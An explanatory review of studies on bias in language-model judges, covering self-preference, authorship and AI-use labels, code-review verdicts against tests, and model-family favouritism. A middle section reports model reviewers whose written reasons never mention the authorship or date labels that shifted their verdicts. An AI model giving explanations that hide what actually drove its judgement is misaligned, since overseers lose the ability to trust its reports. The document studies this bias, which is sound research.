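When labels name real models, gpt-oss might judge OpenAI models leniently because it is one or because OpenAI is famous. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated these two possible causes by labelling work only as the reviewer's own or another model's, without naming any model.

They also wanted to remove writing style, which can give an author away. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the same list of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as descriptions of a character or an event, and picked the 20 most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times, for 300 selections in total. Nobody wrote the stories, so the selections differed only in which sentences they contained. A simple classifier still identified which model had made a selection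 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

In the blind stage, all ten models rated every selection three times on four qualities, including originality and coherence, using a scale of 1 to 7. Seven gave their own selections higher scores on average, and Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points. But nearly all the other reviewers also rated Kimi's selections highly, so its preference mostly reflected the quality of those selections. Chae and colleagues excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which barely distinguished between selections, and adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each reviewer. The remaining preference for a reviewer's own selections was 0.003 points, with a 95% range of −0.05 to +0.06.

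Dropping two reviewers changes the result, since the same calculation with all ten gives a preference of 0.18 points. An analysis of all ten that let the preference vary by model found no significant preference overall but large differences between models.

The second stage added labels. For each reviewer, the researchers made 40 pairs of selections that it had rated almost equally without labels. One selection in each pair was the reviewer's own and the other was by another model. The reviewer then rated every selection twice, once under each label ("your own selection" and "another language model"), so each label was true half the time. The table gives the average scores.

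| | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Really its own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label shifted the score by about 0.43 points, regardless of who had made the selection. The true source made almost no difference, as expected after the matching. All ten models gave higher scores to work labelled as their own, with increases ranging from 0.19 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.65 for Qwen3.6-35B.

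Compared with their blind scores, six models gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for work labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's. These shifts are less certain than the 0.43-point gap, because the blind prompt had no line about authorship and any such line might affect scores. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, gave lower scores with either label than with none.

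A model reviewing code usually can't tell from the code alone whether it wrote it. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) showed current models a single program and asked whether it was theirs. Their balanced accuracy was 49% to 58%, where guessing gives 50%. A label therefore gives the reviewer information it would otherwise lack. A coding agent that checks its own changes in the same conversation needs no label, because the conversation already shows who wrote them.

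Story elements are very different from pull requests, and no selection is objectively correct. Chae and colleagues therefore repeated the labelled stage with 85 pairs of research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or about 2% of the scale's length, compared with 7% for the story selections. Novelty and excitement scores also rose, but feasibility scores fell by 0.12 points. This pattern may reflect a stereotype that a model's own ideas are fresh but hard to carry out, rather than simple favouritism.

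### Human and AI labels on writing

Most other label experiments compare "a human wrote this" with "an AI wrote this", and work with the human label is usually judged more favorably. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two short stories in each of 100 pairs, all written by people. When the first story had the human label and the second the AI label, GPT-4o chose the first 78% of the time. With the labels swapped, it chose the first 62% of the time, a shift of 16 percentage points. Gemini's choices shifted by 22 points.

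They also tried the labels "unknown source" and, in some tests, "human expert", and concluded that the models rank authors in the order expert, human, AI, unknown. The strongest evidence in that ranking is for the preference for humans over AI in stories. On 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, the same swap changed the result by only 4 points for GPT-4o and 6 for Gemini, and a difference of four verdicts could easily disappear with a different sample of questions. The evidence for the top of the ranking comes only from GPT-4o. The expert label beat the unknown source by 18 points and the human label beat it by 7, but no test compared expert and human directly.

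A larger literary experiment found a stronger effect. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 versions from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write a competing version of each and asked 13 models which of the two better matched the style. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49% of the time. With correct labels the share fell to 30%, and with swapped labels it rose to 64%. Swapping the correct labels shifted the models' choices by 34 points, 2.5 times the 14-point shift among 556 human participants.

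Queneau is a celebrated writer, so his name could have added to the bias toward the human label. To check this, Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "an award-winning AI" against an unnamed human. Both versions produced a similar bias.

*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in health advice. Eight models rated their trust in answers to 150 health questions, some written by professionals and some by GPT-4o, with true and false labels on both. All eight trusted an answer more when it was labeled as human-written. Averaged over the labels, they also trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals'. So a model can prefer the way AI writes and still rate a text lower when it is labeled as AI-written. Hiding the label would remove only that penalty.

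Sun and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each piece of text while computing its output, in several open models. The label got more attention per word than the answer did. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because attention doesn't show what caused the score, and a label of a few words will tend to have a high average if any of those words matter.

### Where the label has less effect

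The clearest counterexample is *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), in which 505 people and three models rated readers' comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, and the authorship labels ranged from "human" to "AI", with mixed authorship in between. People rated fallacious comments about 3.4 out of 5 for logical accuracy when the label was "human" or "human with AI assistance", and between 2.4 and 2.6 under the other labels. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave nearly the same ratings under every label. Their scores varied slightly with the label overall, but no two labels differed significantly.

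Two of those models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also rated the health answers, where the label did affect trust, so the difference probably comes from the task. A reviewer can check a short argument for a fallacy by reading it but needs outside evidence to check medical advice, and the quality of style is even harder to settle.

In the LessWrong experiment, with reasoning switched off and instructions in English, Qwen could hardly tell buggy programs from clean ones, which left plenty of room for the name to influence its judgments. Code should be closer to the logic task than this result suggests, because a bug is either there or not. In the earlier pairwise experiment, the notes attached to one of the two programs also influenced the reviewer most when it was unsure.

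Newer models still react to labels, but less strongly. Popov changed only a document's filename, trying "ChatGPT", "Claude" and "Gemini" as well as human names. On 90 AI-written texts, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all gave lower scores when the filename contained an AI's name instead of a person's, by 0.11 to 0.13 points out of 10. On his own four texts, an AI name lowered GPT's scores by 0.09 points and Gemini's by 0.20 but raised Claude's by 0.12, compared with a human name or no name.

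Popov's results on single documents are less stable than those averages. Claude scored the economics exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename named Claude than when it named a rival, but it scored the book extract 0.56 points lower. The results also varied with how the reviewer received the document. In one check, the exam answer scored 0.69 points higher with a "Claude" filename than with a neutral one when both the text and the filename were in the prompt. The difference was 0.01 points when Popov instead had one Claude model launch the reviewers, and −0.28 when those reviewers opened an uploaded file.

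Such instability makes an older result about model names less convincing. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models pick the best of three blog posts on each of ten topics. The label "Claude" helped a post and the label "Gemini" hurt it, regardless of which model wrote it. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time under their true label and 18% when they were labelled as Gemini's. These swings are so large partly because the researchers changed all three labels at once and each vote could go to only one post. When the models scored each post instead, no label changed the score by more than 12 points out of 100. Agreement among three reviewers on ten blog topics in 2025 is also weak evidence of a lasting reputation, and the reviewers in the code experiment did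 not share a ranking.

### Whether reviewers mention the label

Marioriyad and colleagues asked for a short reason with every choice. None of the reasons mentioned the label, even when swapping the labels had reversed the verdict. The reasons described the winning text as clearer or more complete.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six models, found more variation. For stories, the preference for the human label over the AI label ranged from 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 for Gemma 3 27B, and no model mentioned the label in more than 2% of its explanations. The researchers also labelled texts as recent or from 1950. On factual questions, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points towards the answer labelled recent, and none of its explanations mentioned the date. Qwen3-235B's choices shifted by 32 points, and 57% of its explanations mentioned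 the date.

Some models' explanations mentioned labels that had no clear effect on their choices. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's stated ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for factual answers, although swapping "Black" and "White" changed its choices by only 3 points. Gender labels had small, inconsistent effects, and no explanation mentioned them. Labeling an author "educated" rather than "uneducated" shifted Qwen's choices between stories by 74 points, but its explanations mentioned the label in 13% of cases.

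A model that doesn't mention the author in its reasons isn't necessarily concealing anything. The prompt asked why the chosen response was better, and a natural answer describes the response. But the reasons are a poor guide to bias in either direction, so a team that searches its reviewer's comments for remarks about authors could easily conclude that the reviewer is unbiased. Paired audits avoid this problem because they compare verdicts.

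### AI-use statements on research papers

The labels in the experiments above are short, blunt and often false. Real disclosures are longer and describe what the AI did. Leysen and colleagues tested such statements on the 150 ICLR 2027 submissions mentioned earlier. They replaced the text under the heading of each paper's AI-use section and changed nothing else.

The researchers based their wording on the 160 papers they had first drawn. Sixty-one of those reported AI help with writing at most, 37 reported help with code, 37 reported help with the research itself, such as feedback on the design, and 24 reported work that an AI had done largely on its own. None reported using no AI. The researchers wrote one statement for each of these levels and added two for the extremes, no AI at all and a paper "written entirely by generative AI tools". Three more versions each named ChatGPT, Claude or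 Gemini as the research agent.

Six reviewers filled in a form based on ICLR's, which has an overall rating from 0 to 10 in steps of two. Five were language models, which gave a rating either straight away or after writing a review. The sixth was Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of text. Together they produced 23,652 reviews for about $1,380.

The table shows the average difference in rating from the same paper with the no-AI statement, when the reviewers gave only a rating. "N.s." again means not statistically significant, here after correcting for the number of reviewers and settings tested.

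| Reviewer | Writing help | Research agent | AI did everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.01 (n.s.) | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 (n.s.) | −0.13 (n.s.) | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 (n.s.) | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 (n.s.) | −0.14 (n.s.) | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 (n.s.) | −0.09 (n.s.) | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 (n.s.) | −0.48 | −0.52 |

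Saying that an AI helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings of any reviewer that saw those statements (because of cost, Sonnet and Argon saw only the one about writing). The data also rule out a large penalty, since no 95% range extends more than 0.21 points below the no-AI rating. Disclosing that AI was used as an assistant therefore seems to lower these reviewers' ratings little, if at all.

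The research-agent statement lowered ratings from three of the six models. Argon lowered its rating for 44 papers and raised it for 8, while Sonnet lowered 20 and raised 2. Writing a review first reduced the penalty to 0.32 points for Argon and 0.13 for Sonnet. It reduced the effect of the AI-author statement on Flash's ratings far more, from 4.12 points to 0.51. Perhaps a reviewer that has just listed a paper's strengths relies less on a single sentence about its origin.

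Naming the agent made little difference. Haiku, a Claude model, gave its smallest penalty to the agent named Claude, and Flash, a Gemini model, gave its smallest to the one named Gemini. Both models could be favouring their own families, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its smallest penalty to Claude, and the researchers didn't test whether the penalties differed between the named agents.

The wording of the statements could contribute to the penalties. The research-agent statement lists every agentic task at once, while most real statements list one or two. The AI-author statement is the only statement of AI use that doesn't say the authors take responsibility for the content, and a reviewer could reasonably object to a paper without that assurance, whoever wrote it. The language models ran at low reasoning effort, and none came from OpenAI.

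### From a lower rating to a rejected paper

Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference to find out how a seemingly small average penalty, 0.19 points on a scale of 10, affects decisions. One model reviewer rates all 150 papers, and the conference accepts the best 27.4%, or about 41 papers, matching ICLR's acceptance rate in 2026. All the papers start with the no-AI statement. The researchers then switched one accepted paper at a time to the research-agent statement and checked whether its new rating still placed it among the best.

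Reviews of the same paper can differ by chance, so the researchers subtracted the share of accepted papers that a second review with the no-AI statement would reject. The table shows the result in percentage points.

| Reviewer | Extra rejections | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, rating only | 18 | 7 to 33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, rating only | 16 | 8 to 24 |
| Jev, most likely rating | 13 | 4 to 23 |
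| Claude Sonnet 5.5, after a review | 10 | 1 to 21 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, after a review | 8 | 2 to 14 |

All but the fourth remained significant after the correction. The 8 to 18 points correspond to about three to seven of the 41 papers.

Sonnet's small average penalty leads to so many rejections because the form's ratings come in steps of two points. Most papers keep their rating, but a minority drop a whole step, which is enough to bring an accepted paper level with the rejected ones. A finer scale can increase the number of extra rejections. Jev's probabilities also allow a weighted average, which can fall anywhere between two steps. By that measure, the research-agent statement lowered the scores of 144 of the 150 papers, by an average of 0.44 points, and the extra rejections rose from 13 percentage points to 77. Many papers had nearly equal averages, so even a slight drop moved a paper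 below others. No review form uses such an average, but a team that ranks changes by a model's average score could have the same problem.

The simulation covers only the case where one paper discloses using an agent and all the others claim to have used no AI. If every paper disclosed this and lost the same number of points, the ranking wouldn't change. Real conferences also combine several reviews, which should reduce the effect of one reviewer's penalty.

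### Whether honest disclosure is punished

Disclosure rules work only if authors lose little by being honest. These experiments suggest that authors lose little by disclosing that AI assisted them, and that the penalty for disclosing more depends on the reviewer. An author whose AI agent ran the experiments would do better to report only help with writing. Argon's ratings were about 0.4 points higher under that statement. The author might not have to lie. Leysen and colleagues found that most real statements say AI "assisted" or "helped", words that fit almost any share of the work.

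Leysen and colleagues' model reviewers lowered the rating without checking anything beyond the paper. One could defend this penalty because errors in experiments that an AI ran may not be visible in the paper, but Leysen and colleagues argue that such doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the evidence, code and data.

On this view, gpt-oss's response to AI names was more acceptable than that of the paper reviewers. Its reviews included requests for a three-minute test, which delays a clean program slightly and catches a broken one. But these requests were less common when the "submitted by" line was missing, so a developer in a hurry would learn to leave it out. With Qwen in English, a developer would do best to write "Claude" whichever model had done the work. Because such a label is easy to omit or fake, it stops being useful evidence once authors know that it affects the verdict.

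Disclosing AI help may also lower some authors' ratings more than others'. Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, collected 1,970 human and 2,520 model ratings of one news article written by a person. Both people and models rated the article slightly lower when it included a statement that AI tools had helped. In the models' ratings, but not the people's, the effect of the disclosure also depended on the author's stated race and gender. The study used only one article, so the pattern could be specific to that text, and nobody appears to have tested the same combination on code.

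## Comparing model verdicts with tests and human ratings

Removing names and labels from a prompt doesn't hide the style of the work, so a reviewer may still treat a person's code differently from a model's, or one model's code differently from another's. Because researchers can't change who wrote a finished function, they compare each verdict with a *ground truth*, an independent standard of quality such as test results or human ratings. If two groups' code passes its tests equally often, but a reviewer approves 80% of one group's code and 60% of the other's, the reviewer is overrating the first group or underrating the second.

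These comparisons use real differences between authors, which a paired audit can only imitate. But they are easier to misread, because the groups' work differs in many ways at once and the tests and human ratings are themselves flawed.

### Code by people and code by models

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) compares eight models' verdicts on code with test results. Each programming problem came with a description, tests and a human-written function, and the eight models wrote solutions too. The models then read one function at a time, along with the description, and decided whether the function was correct. All eight models date from 2023, and GPT-4-turbo was the best judge.

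For each judge and each source of code, the researchers calculated a *bias coefficient*:

*bias coefficient = share of functions the judge accepted − share that passed their tests.*

A positive coefficient means the judge overrates the code, and a negative one means the judge underrates it. The table shows the Java results for the five most reliable judges. The first column is a new average over the eight models that wrote code.

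| Judge | Model-written code | Human-written code | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | +0.30 | −0.36 | 0.66 |
| CodeLlama 13B | +0.33 | −0.42 | 0.75 |
| CodeLlama 34B | +0.44 | −0.27 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +0.09 | −0.72 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4-turbo | +0.28 | −0.47 | 0.75 |

All eight judges underrated human-written code, with an average coefficient of −0.37, and on average they all overrated model-written code. For the five judges in the table, the human-written average is −0.45. (The paper's own table has the labels of these two averages the wrong way round.)

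Most of this apparently strong bias against people comes from the choice of functions. Crupi and colleagues kept a problem only if its human-written function passed the tests. All the human-written code is therefore correct, and its coefficient can't rise above zero. GPT-4-turbo's −0.47 means that the model rejected 47% of that code. By contrast, the published figures imply that only about a third of the model-written Java functions passed.

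A judge that ignored the code and accepted half of the functions at random would have a coefficient of 0.50 − 1 = −0.50 for the human-written functions and 0.50 − 0.33 = +0.17 for the model-written ones. This gap of 0.67 would arise without any bias, and the gaps in the table are not much larger.

The part above 0.67 still matters, because it equals the difference in how often the judge accepted the two kinds of code. GPT-4-turbo accepted about 60% of the model-written functions, although only a third of them worked, and 53% of the human-written ones, which all worked. Even a mediocre judge should have accepted the human-written code more often. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human-written code seems less natural to a model. Alternatively, the human-written functions may have relied more on code elsewhere in the project, which the judges couldn't see. The researchers read a sample of wrongful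 rejections and found that missing context was one cause, but the most common was that the judge had reported a fault that didn't exist.

The judges were also poor at the task. GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the broken ones. Its verdicts changed on 21% of a set of correct Java functions after harmless edits, such as replacing one kind of loop with another. Any bias measured in these models is therefore a poor guide to the size of bias in current reviewers.

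Five of the models also rated short written summaries of code, and GPT-4-turbo was, if anything, more generous to the human-written ones than to its own. Three human raters scored each summary from 1 to 5. On how fully the Java summaries covered the code, the human-written ones averaged 2.97 and GPT-4-turbo's averaged 4.68. GPT-4-turbo overrated the human-written summaries by 0.29 points and its own by 0.13. But it could overrate its own by at most 0.32 points, because their average was already so close to 5. In both experiments, the group with the better work had less room to be overrated.

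### Criteria that models and people weigh differently

Tests can't determine whether code is clear, so studies of clarity must rely on people's judgement. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) used developers' choices between two models' suggestions, with about 500 choices in each of three settings: completing code in an editor, editing a highlighted passage on request, and answering programming questions in a chat. Thirteen judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then compared the same pairs.

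The best judge in each setting agreed with the developer 68% of the time on completions, 56% on edits and 67% in chat, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the two candidates swapped places. Guessing would give 50%. In a sample of 30 pairs per setting, the majority of a group of annotators matched the original developer's choice 83% of the time on completions, 67% on edits and 70% in chat. In chat, the best judge therefore agreed with the developer about as often as the annotators' majority did, though 30 pairs is a small sample and the judge's figure leaves out its inconsistent verdicts.

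To find out what the disagreements were about, the researchers listed criteria such as clarity and error handling. A language model marked which candidate in each pair did better on each criterion. The researchers then used regression to estimate how strongly each criterion predicted the developers' choices and each judge's choices. A judge overweights a criterion if it predicts that judge's choices more strongly than the developers' choices.

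Eight criteria had significantly different weights. For completions, the judges gave too much weight to whether the code matched the required logic and too little to whether it was explicit and clear. They also underweighted clarity in edits. In chat, they overweighted explanations of the code and underweighted detail specific to the user's problem.

In one example, two completions calculate how long a stock price has been at or below its current level. One writes out the first day's result as a special case, and the other is shorter, with a single loop that covers every day. The developer chose the version with the special case, while five of the eight judges with a consistent verdict chose the single loop.

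A preference like this could lead to indirect bias if some engineers write more explicit code than others, because a reviewer with these weights would give them less credit than their colleagues would. But models wrote both candidates in every pair, so the study can't show whether the judges favour models over people, or one group of people over another.

The newest models also criticise different parts of a paper than people do. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 to review 800 recent conference papers with long appendices. About half or more of the weaknesses the models listed came at least partly from the appendix. The share was 62% for ICLR 2027 submissions, compared with 8.4% in people's reviews for ICLR 2021 to 2024.

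The difference is smaller if we exclude criticisms that also draw on the main text, with 14.2% of the models' criticisms and 4.4% of the people's coming from the appendix alone. The models and people also reviewed different papers from different years. The papers the models reviewed had appendices of at least 15 pages, compared with at least 10 for those people reviewed, so the models may have had more appendix material to criticise. But this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because GPT-5 went through the same procedure and drew far fewer criticisms from the appendix than the newer OpenAI models did.

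Reading the appendix closely isn't necessarily a fault, since an error there is still an error, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't check whether the criticisms were correct or lowered the scores. If the number of criticisms does affect the score, authors who document their work thoroughly could be scored lower because they give the reviewer more to criticize. The models may also be influencing what human reviewers focus on. In people's reviews for ICLR 2027, the appendix share rose to 27.6%, probably because many reviewers now use these models.

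### Two explanations for self-preference

Crupi and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo overrated its own code more than other models' code, but the effect was negligible. Other studies have reported much stronger self-preference.

One explanation is that a model recognises its own text and favours it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, credit this idea to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found in 2024 that models better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. This explanation looks weak for code. When Barkhordar and Thapa showed current models a single program without a label, the models could barely tell whether they had written it.

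The other explanation is that models give higher ratings to text they find predictable. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and choosing one that is fairly likely. Its own text is therefore more predictable to it than a person's text. A judge that rates predictable text more highly will rate its own text more highly, even without recognising it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) attributes this explanation to Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024).

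If recognition is the cause, the advantage should go mainly to people who use the same model as the reviewer. If predictability is the cause, people who use a similar model, or who happen to write like one, should also get some of the advantage, and people with unusual phrasing would be at a disadvantage even if none of their competitors used AI.

### When a judge votes for its own wrong answer

A model that often votes for its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting how often the model's answer really was better:

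*apparent bias = how often the judge votes for itself − how often its answer is better.*

If a model judge picks its own programs in 70% of comparisons, and its programs do better on tests in 60%, the apparent bias is 10 percentage points. A more direct measure is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse, since every such pick is a mistake.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) points out a problem with this measure too. The questions a model answered wrongly tend to be ones it doesn't understand, so it will also struggle to judge other answers to them. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer about half the time, even with no self-preference.

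Their solution is a second comparison with the same question and the same opponent:

1. The judge compares its own wrong answer with another model's right answer, and the researchers record the probability that it votes for its own.
2. The researchers replace the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question.
3. The judge compares that answer with the same right answer, and the researchers record the probability that it votes for the wrong one.
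4. They subtract the second probability from the first.

Only the excess counts as self-preference. For subjective tasks such as translation, "right" and "wrong" mean better and worse as judged by other models.

The table shows some of the results for short Python programs, where tests determined which program was right. The first column is the average probability that the judge voted for its own wrong program, and the second is how much higher this is than for other models' wrong programs.

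| Judge | Vote for its own wrong program (%) | Excess (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.0 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25.8 | +6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.8 | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7 | +9.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0 | +8.4 |

The smallest Qwen model voted for its own wrong programs half the time, but it was just as likely to vote for anyone else's, so it was probably guessing. On the older measure, this would look like serious bias. On average, the eleven judges in this test voted for their own wrong programs 33% of the time, about 4 points more often than for others' wrong programs. The difference was statistically significant for seven of them.

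Roytburg and colleagues applied the method to 37,448 comparisons from four earlier lines of research, covering tasks from mathematics to news summaries. The method removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo even preferred other models' inferior news summaries to their own. When Chae and colleagues adjusted for quality in their experiment, the average preference for a model's own unlabelled work also nearly disappeared.

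The remaining tenth is an average, and some models are well above it. On a multiple-choice exam, the excess for the five Qwen2.5 models rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points to 19.3, and for Llama 3.3 70B it was 23.3 points. These results are a reason not to dismiss self-preference in larger reviewers, although all these models are now old.

Two wrong answers can also differ in quality. A judge could reasonably prefer a program that fails on a single unusual input to one that fails on every input. The researchers checked for this by using only replacements that had the same wrong answer as the judge, or only replacements from models of similar overall ability, and got similar results.

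The method could also hide a judge's preference for models in its own family. If the third model belongs to that family and the judge favours all its members, subtracting one probability from the other removes part of that preference from the result.

### Favouring the same model family

Awuni and colleagues measured family preference directly, using two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, all open models from 2024. Judges from each family compared every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 general prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgements. No model judged its own answers.

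Awuni and colleagues tested for bias by comparing how well a model family's answers do with their own family's judge and with the other three judges. The answers are identical in both cases, so their quality can't explain any difference. Checking only whether a judge chooses its own family's answers more often than other families' would confuse bias with quality, because a strong family's answers deserve to win more often.

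| Answers from | Support from own family's judge (%) | Support from the other judges (%) | Lift (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |

(The lifts come from unrounded figures.) Yi's judge was generous to Yi's weak answers, choosing them about half the time when the other judges chose them only 42% of the time. Without that comparison, Yi's judge would have looked fair. Qwen's judge looked the most biased when measured only by how often it chose its own model's answers, largely because those answers were good.

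The family effect didn't shrink when the researchers adjusted for human ratings of the answers, but it fell by 61% in their regression when they adjusted for how predictable the answers were to the judge. On average, each word or piece of a word in a same-family answer was about twice as probable to the judge as one in another family's answer. Since the judges were reading other models' text, the reduction fits the predictability explanation better than the idea that a model recognises its own work. But the researchers didn't vary predictability while keeping quality fixed, so they present the link as a correlation, not a cause.

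The judges were also very sensitive to the order of the answers, and chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. Random error alone can't easily produce a figure that high. If a judge has a stable preference and picks the preferred answer with probability *p* each time, the chance that its two verdicts disagree is

*2p(1 − p),*

which is never more than 50%. Gemma's judge changed its choice in 78.8% of pairs, so it must often have been following the position. The researchers counted every such reversal as a tie, which removes the effect of position but also hides any family preference in those pairs. The lifts could therefore be too low.

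The same pattern could arise in a team whose engineers use coding tools from several model families and whose reviewer is a model from one of them. But Awuni and colleagues tested general questions, not code, and an increase of 3 to 8 points in a forced choice doesn't translate directly into more approvals.

### People who write without a model

Some of the largest gaps appear when a model compares its own prose with a person's. Xu and colleagues used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. Nine models each wrote a new version of a candidate's short self-summary, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its summary with the candidate's and chose the one it judged stronger.

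Xu and colleagues report a bias of 82% for GPT-4o after adjusting for features of the text such as length and tone. This is the difference between the probability that GPT-4o would choose its own summary (about 91%) and the probability that it would choose the person's (about 9%). The bias was between 67% and 79% for the other large models, while the smallest model showed no preference.

However, the summaries may not have been equally informative. In one of the paper's examples, the human-written summary describes a friendly attitude and an ability to solve network problems. GPT-4-turbo's summary mentions a degree, two languages and high customer satisfaction ratings, all drawn from the rest of the résumé. A recruiter who saw only the two summaries could reasonably prefer GPT-4-turbo's.

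Xu and colleagues found that most of the models still preferred their own version, though less strongly, when they had only reworded a person's summary without changing the facts. In a smaller test with three of the models, each still tended to choose its own summary even where human raters had preferred the person's.

It is less clear that this is *self*-preference. When the alternative came from another model, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Measured against the human ratings, no model had a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's. The study also never asked a model to choose between a person's summary and one by a different model. The results would look much the same if the judges liked the way models write in general, as the models in Sun and colleagues' health-advice experiment seemed to. In that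 case, people who use no model would be at a disadvantage, while those who use a different model from the employer's would lose little.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool had ten résumés from five people, with one version written by a human and one by the judge for each person. The judge chose four of the ten, so each version would have a 40% chance if there were no bias. The judge's own versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than the human-written ones, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. If these percentages are relative increases, the chance for a human-written version fell from 40% to between 31% and 36%. The simulation didn't include anyone who had used a different model, so it doesn't show how such candidates would fare.

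Pull requests also contain prose, in their titles and descriptions. An engineer who writes these without help might face a similar disadvantage. However, a code reviewer can also examine the change itself, while the résumé judges had only a short summary.

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference outside hiring. They had models choose between comparable items, such as goods for sale or academic submissions, one described by a person and the other by a model. On average, the models chose the item with the model-written description more often than people did. Comparing the models with people helps separate bias from quality, because if the model-written descriptions were better, people should have preferred them just as often. This assumes that people and models look for the same things in a description, and the developers' choices between code suggestions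 give some reason to doubt that.

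## Records and surveys of working teams

An experimenter can give an AI reviewer the same code under different authors' names. On GitHub, the reviewer usually sees each change under only one author, so its records show how many comments different authors got, but not how many the same code would have got under another name. Researchers published several large studies of these records in 2026, but none of the comparisons described here isolates the effect of the author.

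### AI reviewers on GitHub

The most useful comparison is in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which compares pull requests written by AI agents with ones written by people, using only projects that had both. The data come from AIDev, a public dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests. The shares in the table are new calculations from the paper's published counts.

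| | Written by an AI agent | Written by a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Share with comments from an AI | 65% | 49% |
| AI comments on each of those | 2.66 | 2.05 |
| Share with comments from a person | 30% | 31% |
| Human comments on each of those | 2.19 | 2.57 |

AIs commented on agents' work more often than on people's, and left about 30% more comments when they did. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI reviewers are harsher on agents, because not every comment is a complaint. Duma and colleagues also didn't adjust for the size or complexity of the changes, and a longer change gives a reviewer more to comment on. Agents reply to reviewers on their own pull requests, and the count may include those replies. Both columns cover the same projects, but a project with an AI reviewer that comments heavily could supply much more of one column than of the other.

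The differences between agents are far larger. According to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), bots left an average of 1.25 comments on each pull request by GitHub's Copilot and 0.02 on each one by OpenAI's Codex. People also commented more on Copilot's pull requests, averaging 1.31 comments on each, compared with 0.05 for Codex, and 98% of Codex's pull requests had no comments at all. Most of the gap is probably due to which pull requests were reviewed, rather than what reviewers thought of them.

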